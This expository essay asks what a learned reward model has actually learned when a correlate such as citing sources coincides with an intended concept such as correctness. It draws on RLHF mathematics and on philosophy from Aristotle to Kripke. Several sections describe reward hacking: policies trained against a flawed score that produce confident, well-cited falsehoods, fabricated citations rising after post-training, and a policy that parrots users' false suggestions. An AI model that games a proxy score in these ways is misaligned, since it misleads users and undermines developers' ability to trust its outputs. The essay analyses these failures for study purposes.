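# Intended concepts and coextensive correlates in learned reward models

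## What a reward model learns from, and where the question arises

A reward model gives a numerical score to the outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answers. Developers fit it to human judgements about which outputs are better, then train the system to produce outputs that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The quality that the designer wants the score to measure, such as helpfulness or correctness, is the intended concept. But the reward model receives these judgements only as labels on particular outputs, and every output has many features. If some other feature is present in every output that the raters preferred, the labels fit a score for that feature just as well as a score for the intended concept. This raises the question of which one the reward model has learned, and how anyone could find out.

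Reward models exist because many goals are hard to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would measure success, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. But people can usually recognise the behaviour they want, and in some domains they find it easier to compare two attempts than to grade one. Asking a person about every attempt would take far too long, so Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on a modest number of comparisons and used it in place of the person. Their systems learned Atari games and simulated robot movements with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

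RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes it from instruction tuning, which teaches a language model the question-and-answer format, and from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the output. A learned reward model is useful where no such check exists, which also means nobody can look up whether an answer deserved its high score.

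### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking which one the rater preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed raters a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. To build their reward model, they took a language model already tuned to write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result to predict the raters' choices.

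A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores with choices. Write r(y) for the score of output y, with the prompt held fixed. Then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also treats the formula as a model of noisy judgement, in which each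 output has a hidden value for the rater, a random disturbance shifts that value at the moment of judging, and the rater picks the output with the higher shifted value.

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood. For each pair the formula assigns some probability to the choice that the rater actually made, and training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices, taken together, as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

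−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

A pair in which the preferred output scores 2 higher than the other adds about 0.13 to the total loss. If the preferred output scores 2 lower, the pair adds about 2.13, and training moves the two scores to reverse their order. The loss depends on the two outputs and the label, not on the rater's reason for the choice. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) remark in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that this reason is generally unknown, perhaps even to the rater.

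### Training a policy against the score

The system that produces the outputs is the policy. With a reward model in hand, developers have the policy respond to a large number of prompts, score the responses, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. They seldom train for the score alone. The usual objective is

average of r(y) − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

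KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

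This trade-off has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting policy) × e^(r(y)/β).

High-scoring answers become more likely and the rest become less likely, and this shift is larger when β is small. An answer that the starting policy would never give keeps zero probability whatever its score.

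Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to different degrees against one reward model and had people judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training they got worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. In experiments where a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the human rater, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The paper cautions that this result may depend on training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy follows a faulty score but does not correct the score.

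Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this method by substituting the best-policy formula into the maximum-likelihood objective. The trained policy's probabilities imply a reward, so one can still ask what that reward measures.

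### Correct answers that cite a source

Suppose a designer wants a chatbot to answer factual questions correctly, and raters compare pairs of answers without error. In every training pair, the preferred answer is correct and cites a source, while the rejected answer is wrong and cites nothing. Correctness is the intended concept. Citing a source is a correlate, meaning a feature distinct from the intended concept that accompanies it in the training cases. The two are coextensive in this training set, meaning they apply to exactly the same answers.

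Such data can easily arise because the answers in the pairs typically come from a language model. If that model tends to cite sources when it knows the answer, citations and correct answers will tend to appear together in the pairs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same observation about tone, noting that if sounding confident correlates with being correct in the base model's outputs, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly.

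Suppose one reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and ignores citations, while another gives 2 points for a citation and ignores correctness. On every training pair, both score the preferred answer 2 points higher, so both predict the label with the same 88% probability, and maximum likelihood cannot favor either model. They disagree about kinds of answers that are missing from the training pairs. A correct answer without a citation gets 2 points from the correctness model and none from the citation model, and a wrong answer with a citation gets the reverse. Each of these is a discriminating case, a case where only one of the intended concept and the correlate is present, so that a score or label can distinguish them. Since only differences between scores are meaningful, the cleanest test is to compare a model's scores for the two answers.

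Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, print a real case of this sort, with attractive presentation in place of citation. The prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is long, with bold type and several paragraphs, and blames a non-existent "autumn hormone"; the other is short, plain and right. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, gave the wrong answer −3.0312 and the right one −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula that gap amounts to a 50.4% chance that a rater would prefer the wrong answer, so this is a near tie where there should have been a clear winner, and a single example can only illustrate. The larger test in the same paper is more telling. On pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, FsfairX picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was the longer of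 the two and 78% of the time when it was the shorter. (Pairs with a short winner may be harder in other ways too.)

The designer's choice of reward model matters mainly because discriminating cases come up. They come up because the policy writes new answers, and its habits may not match the training pairs. For example, on a hard question the starting policy might cite a source only occasionally, and usually be wrong when it does. With β at 0.5, a lead of 2 points multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^4, or about 55. The best-policy formula then gives the following shares (the starting figures are invented, and the rest are rounded).

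| Answer | Starting policy | Trained on the citation score | Trained on the correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cites a source | 5% | 23% | 14% |
| Correct, no citation | 30% | 3% | 83% |
| Wrong, cites a source | 15% | 70% | 1% |
| Wrong, no citation | 50% | 4% | 3% |

The starting policy already produces both discriminating cases, correct answers without citations and wrong answers with citations. Training on the citation score nearly eliminates the first and makes the second the normal output. The average score rises from 0.4 to about 1.9, while the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 26%. This happens because, on a hard question, the policy can add a citation far more easily than it can get the answer right. The same flawed score would do little harm on an easy question, where nearly every cited answer is correct.

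Real raters are less consistent than the ones in the example. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of users' votes on chatbots that search the web, found that users' preference was associated almost as strongly with citations irrelevant to the claim they accompanied (coefficient 0.27) as with supporting ones (0.29). Raters like these would strengthen the link between citations and high scores. The raters in *SciArena* (2025), who were researchers judging answers about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found that a larger number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while a greater variety of sources raised it by 1.8. Whether citation is a correlate worth worrying about therefore depends on who the raters are and what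 they are rating.

### Failures with other causes

The failure in the example is usually called reward misgeneralisation. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) lists it alongside misspecified models and ambiguous preferences. However, a chatbot could produce well-referenced falsehoods for other reasons, which call for different fixes.

The designer may have written the score by hand and chosen the wrong thing to measure. ROUGE, a formula for grading summaries, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. What it measures is clear, but overlap is a poor stand-in for quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from their earlier models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models they had trained with human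 feedback. Fixing this problem starts with a better formula. In the citation example, by contrast, nobody specified citations anywhere, and inspecting the designer's instructions would reveal no mistake.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an infallible checker replaces the reward model and rewards only correct answers, but in every training prompt the user suggests an answer that happens to be true. A policy that simply repeats the suggestion gets full marks. When a user later suggests something false, the policy repeats that too. As in the citation example, a correlate stands in for what the designer meant, but here the correlation is in the policy's training prompts rather than the reward model's training pairs. Scoring the bad answer distinguishes the two failures, because the infallible checker marks it down, whereas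 the citation model gives full marks to a wrong answer that has a reference.

Raters also make plain labelling errors, such as clicking the wrong button when tired. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which makes one label in twenty wrong. If such errors are independent, collecting more labels can correct them: the majority verdict of three raters on the same pair would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. Raters also disagree for other reasons. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. More labels of the same kind would not help the designer in the citation example, because every label is already right and both reward models fit every new pair equally well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many different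 reward functions can fit the feedback even with unlimited data.

The term "reward hacking" describes what a policy does with a flawed score, whatever caused the flaw. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) adopts the definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a policy hacks a reward when it does well by a proxy and worse by the objective behind the proxy. A policy can do that to ROUGE as readily as to a learned citation score. The policy that repeats users' false suggestions does not fit the definition, because the checker gives it a low score for them.

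Naboulsi's own study is close to a real version of the running example. Naboulsi put 900 questions from law, science and medicine to open-weight language models at successive stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, the stage that includes preference training. A simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, with no information on whether the cited works existed, favoured the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. These results would be consistent with a score for looking sourced having shaped the models, or with post-training having merely made them better at following requests for sources. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", and an experiment that changes the reward during training would be needed to settle the question.

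## When two properties apply to the same cases

In the citation example, the correct answers in the training pairs are exactly the answers that cite a source, but correctness and citation are still different properties. Philosophers have studied coinciding properties since antiquity, mostly using people, sets and triangles as examples. Some pairs of properties coincide only in the cases someone happened to collect, while others coincide in every possible case. How a reward model's score can go wrong depends on how far the match extends.

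### Extension and intension

The extension of a term is the class of things the term is true of. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) gives the standard example of two terms with the same extension, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", though Quine wrote only that they are "perhaps" alike in extension. The terms differ in meaning, and discovering that they apply to the same creatures takes dissection, not just thinking about the words.

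Quine used "intension" as another word for meaning, but many philosophers now define a term's intension more exactly, as what the term would apply to in each possible world, or way the world could have been. Two terms have the same intension if they apply to the same things in all of these worlds. An animal with a heart and no kidneys is possible even if none exists, so Quine's two terms differ in intension. "Triangular" and "trilateral" have the same intension, because every possible figure with three angles has three sides. Yet an angle is not a side, so it seems that two properties can apply to the same things in every possible case and still be different. Guigon (2015), in *Coextension and Identity*, uses the two pairs to illustrate contingent and necessary coextension, respectively.

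Guigon also describes temporary coextension. For example, the red things might be exactly the spicy things until one of them turns brown but stays spicy. The match between citation and correctness is similarly limited, but to a dataset rather than a period of time. Calling two properties "coextensive" therefore tells the reader little unless the writer also states the range of cases.

Some philosophers deny that examples like Quine's involve two properties. If a property is just the things that have it, then having a heart and having a kidney are the same property. Guigon defends a version of this view, arguing that a difference in meaning does not prove a difference in the property. For example, "water" and "H2O" had different associations before chemists discovered that water is H2O. This view does not affect the citation example, because many actual answers are correct and cite nothing.

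### Definition and property

In *Topics*, Aristotle distinguished a definition, which gives a thing's essence (what the thing is), from a "property" in his restricted sense, which belongs to every instance of one kind of thing and to nothing else but does not give its essence. His example is the capacity to learn grammar. He thought that all humans and only humans have this capacity, but that being human does not consist in having it. Being human and being able to learn grammar coincided in every known case until the arrival of language models, which arguably can learn grammar too, since they produce grammatical sentences after training on text. Even if they can, what it is to be human has not changed.

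Aristotle also allowed for "temporary" and "relative" properties. Sitting is a temporary property of a man when he is the only one in a group who is sitting. Having two feet is a property of humans relative to horses and dogs, but not relative to birds. Later in the same work, Aristotle insists that anyone who offers a property of the present time must say that it is limited to the present. By this standard, citing a source is a property of correct answers relative to one set of training pairs, and a developer who reports that "the reward model detects correct answers" has omitted that limit.

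His account has an asymmetry that also applies to testing. Showing that two things differ is enough to overthrow a definition, but showing that they are the same is not enough to establish one. Similarly, a single case that separates correctness from citation, and in which the score follows the citation, refutes the claim that the reward model scores correctness alone, but even a thousand cases in which correctness and citation go together do not help establish it.

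### What a thing could not lack

Modern philosophers have often explained essence in terms of necessity. On this modal account, a feature is essential to a thing if the thing could not exist without it. Socrates could have been an architect instead of a philosopher, but many people think he could not have failed to be human. The account seems too coarse to guide definition, however. Every triangle must have three sides and three angles, so the account counts both features as essential, whichever one a geometer uses to define a triangle.

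Fine (1992), in *Essence and Modality*, gives the example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. On the usual view of sets, this set must exist if Socrates does, and he must then belong to it. The modal account treats a thing's necessary features as essential, so it makes membership part of Socrates' essence. Fine objects that nobody has to know about sets to understand what Socrates is. Having Socrates as its member does seem to be part of what the set is, even though the necessity holds in both directions. Fine adds that Socrates is necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower, though nothing in his nature connects him with it. Fine accepts that a thing's essential features are necessary to it, but denies that all its necessary features are essential.

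Some philosophers try to repair the modal account by counting only intrinsic features as essential, meaning those a thing has independently of its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* explains that this handles the set example but may exclude too much. Many people who think a human being could not have come from a different egg and sperm also think this origin is part of what the person is, and origin seems to be a relation to something else.

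Williamson gives a more radical reply in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*, where he doubts the intuition itself. People reach 8 by counting through 7, so they readily accept that being 7 + 1 is essential to 8, but they resist saying the same of 9 − 1. Yet 7 + 1 and 9 − 1 are the same number, so on the ordinary reading of the notation, the two claims are either both true or both false. Williamson suggests that people apply a quick relevance filter, rejecting any statement about what a thing is if it mentions something that seems irrelevant. The same filter would produce Fine's verdict about Socrates. If so, philosophers who build a finer notion of essence to fit such verdicts are overfitting to bad data.

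Williamson's arithmetic shows that intuitions of this type can mislead, but he concedes that he has no comparable proof for Socrates and the set. He also grants that two concepts can differ while picking out the same thing, as "gold" and "the element with atomic number 79" do. That second concession is nearly enough for reward models. The designer's question is what it is for an answer to be correct. This is a question about a quality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from questions about what a particular object is. A defining feature is therefore whatever makes an answer an instance of the intended concept, rather than something that merely accompanies it. For a factual answer, the defining feature of correctness is that things are as the answer says.

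### Approved because good, or good because approved

One fact can explain another even when the two always occur together. The classic discussion is Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* (available in English from the Perseus digital library). Euthyphro proposes that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel, so the same act could please Zeus and offend Cronus, which would make it both holy and unholy. Euthyphro then changes his definition to what all the gods love. If the holy things are the same things that all the gods love, no example can refute this definition. Socrates instead asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

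Socrates argues that being holy and being god-loved must differ. A thing is carried because someone carries it, and likewise god-loved because the gods love it. But Euthyphro agrees that the gods love holy things because they are holy. If being holy and being god-loved were identical, one could replace "holy" with "god-loved" in that statement. The gods would then love things because they are god-loved, which reverses the explanation. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has named something that happens to holiness, not its essence.

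The argument depends on a premise that Euthyphro accepts without argument, that the gods love holy things because they are holy. Someone who thinks that divine love makes things holy would reject this premise. Williamson's doubts also apply to the replacement step. He observes that "because 17² = 289" seems to explain the area of a square with sides of 17 metres, while "because 17² = 17²" does not, though 17² and 289 are the same number. So when a replacement fails after "because", the reason may only be that one wording is more informative.

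The same question applies to raters. Is an answer good because raters approve of it, or do they approve of it because it is good? Correctness clearly doesn't depend on their approval. If the raters had learned the wrong multiplication table, they would have approved of a different answer to 7 × 8, but the right answer would still have been 56. Some other qualities plausibly do depend on people's judgements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes the philosopher Crispin Wright's account of judgement-dependent qualities, which a thing has or lacks depending on the judgements of a suitable subject. Being funny might be one of them. A designer who wants funny jokes may have no standard beyond the amusement of suitable listeners, in which case amusement is the intended concept itself, not a correlate of it. Philosophers have recently shown much interest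 in using Socrates' question to challenge accounts of this type in ethics, according to the encyclopedia entry *Euthyphro Dilemma*.

Anyone who takes this option inherits Euthyphro's first difficulty, because raters quarrel too, as the researchers on the summarisation project did. If approval makes a summary good, the designer has to say whose approval counts. (Training on approval when the designer wanted something else raises problems of its own, which come later.)

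Two properties can apply to the same cases in every possible situation even though one explains the other. For example, a rater who could never make a mistake would approve of all and only the correct answers, and would approve of them because they are correct.

### Five degrees of coincidence

These examples suggest five relations between an intended concept and another feature. Each relation is stronger than the one before it, provided that the policy can produce any answer that the source of the training answers can produce.

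| The two features are | Example | Correctness and citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coextensive in the training sample | Sitting, when one man in the group sits | Yes, by stipulation |
| 2. Coextensive in the training distribution | Citing, if the source model cites exactly when it is right | Possible, but unlikely in real data |
| 3. Coextensive in every case the policy can reach | Hearts and kidneys, for a vet who only ever meets living species | No |
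| 4. Coextensive in every possible case | Three sides and three angles | No |
| 5. Identical in definition | Bachelor and unmarried man | No |

The training sample is the finite set of answers that the developers collected. The training distribution is the process that produced them, meaning the prompts and the model that wrote the answers, and it includes everything that process would go on to produce. A match in the sample is only limited evidence of a match in the distribution. If 1,000 randomly drawn answers include no discriminating case, the process could still produce such cases at a rate of 0.3%, since a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about one time in twenty at that rate. Another million answers would then contain about 3,000 of them. More data from the same process can settle whether the match extends to the distribution, but it can't show whether the match would hold under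 a different process.

Training a policy creates a different process for generating answers. In the hard-question example, even the starting policy produced both correct answers without citations and incorrect answers with them. Correctness and citation therefore coincide at most within the training distribution, and the policy can produce outputs that have one without the other.

A language model normally gives some tiny probability to every possible text, so strictly speaking a policy can reach almost any answer. The best-policy formula gives a more useful measure. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the starting policy and scores 2 points more than everything else. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 55, as in the earlier example, and the answer stays extremely rare. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e^20, or about 485 million, and the answer makes up more than 99% of the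 policy's output. Actual training may never find it, because the policy has to produce an answer before it can learn that the answer scores well. A correlate can therefore be safe under light training and fail under hard training, even with the same reward model and prompts.

For many questions, no score that depends on the text alone could match correctness in every possible case. "The mayor is a woman" may be true this year and false next year, but a fixed reward model that takes only the prompt and answer as input gives it the same score both times. At best, the score matches correctness given the actual facts, and only until those facts change. Arithmetic questions don't have this problem because the facts of arithmetic cannot change.

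The imaginary infallible rater belongs just below the top of the ladder, because this rater's approval coincides with correctness in every possible case but differs from it in definition. Quine would question whether the top rung, sameness of meaning, is clear enough to use. He argued that attempts to explain sameness of meaning are nearly circular, because they rely on truth by definition, which is itself explained through sameness of meaning. But a designer can distinguish correctness from citation on a much lower rung, without relying on sameness of meaning.

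### Whether the upper rungs matter

An engineer might say that only the lower rungs matter, because a reward model is only a function from inputs to scores. If two rules return the same score for every input, they assign the same loss to every training pair. They also lead to the same best policy, which depends on the reward model only through its scores. On this view, the difference between having three sides and having three angles cannot affect anything a chatbot does.

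The argument is sound as a claim about a fixed reward model, as long as "every input" means every text. Two texts can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still receive different scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of telling a job applicant that the chance of success is 40% or that the chance of failure is 60%. The two statements are necessarily equivalent, but people who hear the first are more inclined to expect a good outcome. Raters may well prefer the first too, and a reward model can learn to score it higher.

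One reply to the engineer appeals to new kinds of input. Suppose two reward models judge claims that a number is divisible by 3. One divides the number by 3 and checks for a remainder. The other adds up the written digits and checks whether their sum is divisible by 3, which always gives the right verdict for ordinary decimal numerals. If a user writes six in binary, as 110, the digits add up to 2 and the second model rejects a true claim. This example is a good reason to care about inputs beyond those a policy currently produces. But it does not show that definitions matter over and above scores, because the two models never agreed on every possible text. They seemed equivalent only because the comparison was limited to decimal numerals.

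Editing can reveal a difference between reward models that their scores do not show. Suppose one model recognises triangles by counting sides, another by counting angles, and they score every figure identically. If a developer disables the side counter, the first model stops working while the second works as before. The developer could not have predicted this from even a complete list of both models' scores.

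Retraining can also make models disagree after they have agreed on every input. Let x be the strength of some feature in an answer. One reward model computes its score as w·x with w = 2, and another as a·b·x with a = 2 and b = 1, so both give 2x. If each is then trained for one small step on the same new label, the first model's score changes in proportion to x². The second model's score changes a² + b² = 5 times as much, because both a and b move.

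However, both of these models score the same feature. The retraining example shows that models with identical scores can differ in mechanism, but their later disagreement doesn't show that one of them had learned a different concept. The side counter and the angle counter do respond to different features, but showing this required an intervention on the mechanism. So the engineer is right about a reward model that nobody will change, but wrong to assume that equal scores today guarantee equal scores after further training. Whether a model's mechanism settles which rule it follows is a separate question, discussed next.

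Definitions are also needed to identify errors, a use that the engineer's argument leaves out. Suppose a wrong answer with a citation scores above a correct answer without one. The scores show that the reward model rewards citation here, but not that this is a mistake. A librarian who wanted to collect answers with references would be satisfied. To call the score an error, someone has to know which feature the designer intended. Coextension cannot settle this because it is symmetrical, so it gives no reason to treat correctness rather than citation as the intended feature.

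Knowing why two features coincide also helps a developer find cases where one appears without the other. If correct answers tend to have citations because the model that wrote them cites sources when it knows the answer, the developer should look at models that cite sources whether or not they know the answer.

### Concepts without an essence

Correctness is a convenient example because people largely agree about what makes a factual answer correct. Helpfulness is harder to define. Helpful answers are often complete and clear, but a hint may help a student more than a full solution, and a specialist may prefer a dense answer. Since Wittgenstein wrote about the word "game", many philosophers have held that some concepts are clusters of overlapping features, none of which every instance must have. If helpfulness is like this, one could object that it has no defining feature to contrast with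 a correlate. Citations would then be one more feature that helpful answers tend to have, like accuracy.

Defining features can still be distinguished from correlates when a concept is a cluster. Suppose an answer counts as helpful when it has at least three of four features: accuracy, relevance, clarity and a level that suits the reader. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. But accuracy determines whether the answer is helpful when exactly two of the other three features are present, which happens in three of their eight possible combinations. The same is true of each of the four features. Adding or removing a citation while these four features stay fixed never changes whether the answer is helpful. A defining feature of a cluster concept, then, is one that can change whether something is an instance while the rest of the cluster stays fixed, which a correlate can't do. On this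 account, a reward model that awards points for the citation itself misrepresents helpfulness, just as it misrepresents correctness.

The test requires that one feature can vary while the others stay fixed, so it cannot separate features that coincide in every possible case, such as having three sides and having three angles. Fine would expect this, since the test uses only facts about what is possible. The test works well enough for citation, length or a confident tone, because each can vary independently of accuracy.

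A bigger difficulty is that there is no agreed list of the features or rule for combining them. Quine's remarks on what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication are useful here. To explicate a word is to improve on it by keeping its use in the cases where it is already clear and sharpening it elsewhere. Two equally good explications can disagree about the remaining cases. For example, any sensible definition of "planet" would include Jupiter, but not necessarily Pluto. Quine could write in 1951 that "9" and "the number of planets" name the same thing, but in 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excludes Pluto, leaving eight.

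When a reader wants to know why leaves change colour, a short true explanation is more helpful than a well-presented falsehood under every reasonable definition of "helpful", so a reward model that prefers the falsehood is mistaken. Whether citations make an answer more helpful is less clear. A reference that makes a claim checkable is arguably part of the help for someone surveying a scientific literature, like the SciArena voters, but probably not for someone asking how long to boil an egg. Where reasonable definitions differ on whether citations count, the reward model's score cannot be right or wrong until the designer chooses a definition.

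Socrates may have wanted more than a cluster of features. Ebrey's *Identity and Explanation in the Euthyphro* describes an influential reading on which the answer to "what is the holy?" should identify a more fundamental feature that explains why all holy things are holy, though scholars still disagree about what the dialogue teaches. A cluster does not provide one, because different features explain different cases. But a designer only needs to say which features count and how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Two designers may agree on the four features but disagree about whether great clarity can make up for a small inaccuracy. They then intend different concepts by the same name, and a reward model that fits one concept may not fit the other.

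## What would make it true that a model has learned one concept and not the other

In the citation example, every training label fits both correctness and citation, so the labels alone cannot make it true that the reward model has learned one and not the other. Some further fact would have to make it true, and a well-known philosophical argument concludes that no such fact exists for any rule. The argument was originally about a person doing sums, but it is easily extended to a network trained on labels.

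### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* starts with someone who has examined 1,000 emeralds, found them all green, and concluded that all emeralds are. The reasoning seems good, apparently because instances confirm a generalisation. But suppose an object is grue if it is green and someone observed it before a certain date, such as 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and nobody observed it before then. If all 1,000 emeralds were examined before that date, they are grue as well as green. "All emeralds are grue" then has the same 1,000 instances in its favour, but it implies that an emerald first observed in 2005 is blue. No emerald has to change colour for this to be true. Later emeralds have refuted this version, but a version dated 2050 fits everything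 seen so far.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies a similar trick to meaning. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done fits quus, so if they want to go on as before, perhaps they should answer 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. The sceptic claims that even then, the person would find no fact that settles whether they meant plus or quus. The equivalent for a reward model is a developer who can read every label and weight and has unlimited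 time to study them.

Applied to the citation example, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training record fits both rules, correctness and citation.
2. If the model follows one rule and not the other, some fact about the record or the system makes this so.
3. One can read every such fact as fitting either rule.
4. So nothing makes it true that the model follows one rule and not the other.

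Premise 1 is true by stipulation here, and every finite set of labels fits some pair of conflicting rules. The other two premises can be challenged. Kripke himself called the sceptic's most extreme conclusion, that nobody means anything by any word, "insane and intolerable".

### Behaviour on new cases

The simplest answer is that it depends on the model's dispositions, meaning what it would do given new inputs. If the score followed the citation in a case where citation and correctness diverged, that would rule out the model having learned correctness. This answer works better for a reward model than for a person, because a fixed model has a definite score for every text that fits into its input, whether or not anyone runs it on that text.

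Kripke's sceptic replies by redefining quus so that it matches addition for all numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them, and differs only for larger ones. Similarly, two scoring rules could give the same score to every text within a reward model's input limit and different scores to longer texts. A designer can ignore this possibility because the model will never score texts over the limit.

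Mistakes are a more serious problem for a dispositional account. The notes *rule following* include the objection that if people's dispositions determine which rule they are following, they can never get it wrong. Suppose a reward model prefers the correct answer in 970 out of 1,000 discriminating pairs and the cited answer in the other 30. Those dispositions fit a model that scores correctness with a 3% error rate, but they equally fit one that follows, without error, a more complicated rule that departs from correctness in exactly those 30 pairs. A defender might appeal to what the model would do under ideal conditions, but deciding which conditions are ideal requires knowing which rule the model is supposed to follow.

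### Turning the challenge into a test

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's challenge to argue that success on a finite set of new cases does not show that a language model has learned a general rule. They propose testing whether a model can state a rule and keep applying it as the inputs change.

Their main experiment paired each of 214 school word problems with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one original, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each, so the formula is (a − b − c) × d. In the variant, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 of them for other purposes and sells the rest for $17 each, so the answer is $3,485. Each model solved the variant directly. In a separate test, it wrote a formula for the original problem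 and then applied that formula to the variant's numbers.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two of the ten models, were almost equally good at solving the variants directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. Extending the scale of the numbers reduced these scores to 43.5% and 30.4%. Incorrect formulas were not the main problem, since Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the original problems and, using those formulas, got 181 variants right at the ordinary scale but only 90 at the extended scale.

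Another experiment gave the models a procedure for adding numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. But it had carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right. This result is the most useful here because it shows that a correct answer can be weak evidence of the method that produced it.

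The falling scores are weaker evidence. People also slip when they add 35-digit numbers, and nobody concludes that they mean something other than addition by "plus". Someone who followed quus would make the same mistake every time, but a score that only counts right answers does not show whether the mistakes are consistent or random. A perfect score would not have refuted the sceptic either, since the new tests also cover finitely many cases. The experiments tested open models such as Llama-3.1-70B on tasks with clear rules. They therefore provide little evidence about the strongest current systems, and they do not directly test reward models.

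### What happens inside the model

When a model's behaviour doesn't show which rule it learned, its internal mechanism may. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must change or remove the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, if a developer finds a part that is active for answers with citations, and switching it off removes their 2-point advantage, this is good evidence that the model scores citation. But the developer must also have tested answers that are correct without citations or have citations without being correct, because on the training pairs alone the same part would be active for exactly the correct answers.

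Examining a network's internals can also rule out rival rules. Computing quus requires treating numbers below 57 differently from the rest, so a network whose operations make no such distinction does not compute quus. Similarly, a reward model cannot score answers by the date they were written if nothing in its input depends on that date.

Kripke considers a machine that embodies addition and argues that it does not settle which function is meant, because real machines break down and nothing in the machine itself marks which of its operations are breakdowns. Similarly, a developer might find that one part of a reward model checks an answer's claims and another adds a bonus for citations. The bonus could be a flaw in a model that scores correctness or a proper part of a model that scores well-referenced truth, and neither the weights nor the training objective determines which. Freiesleben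 notes that the objective fixes the best prediction only for inputs with a non-zero probability in the data. If wrong answers with citations never occur in the training distribution, the objective fixes no best prediction for them, so it gives no standard by which the model's scores for them could be errors.

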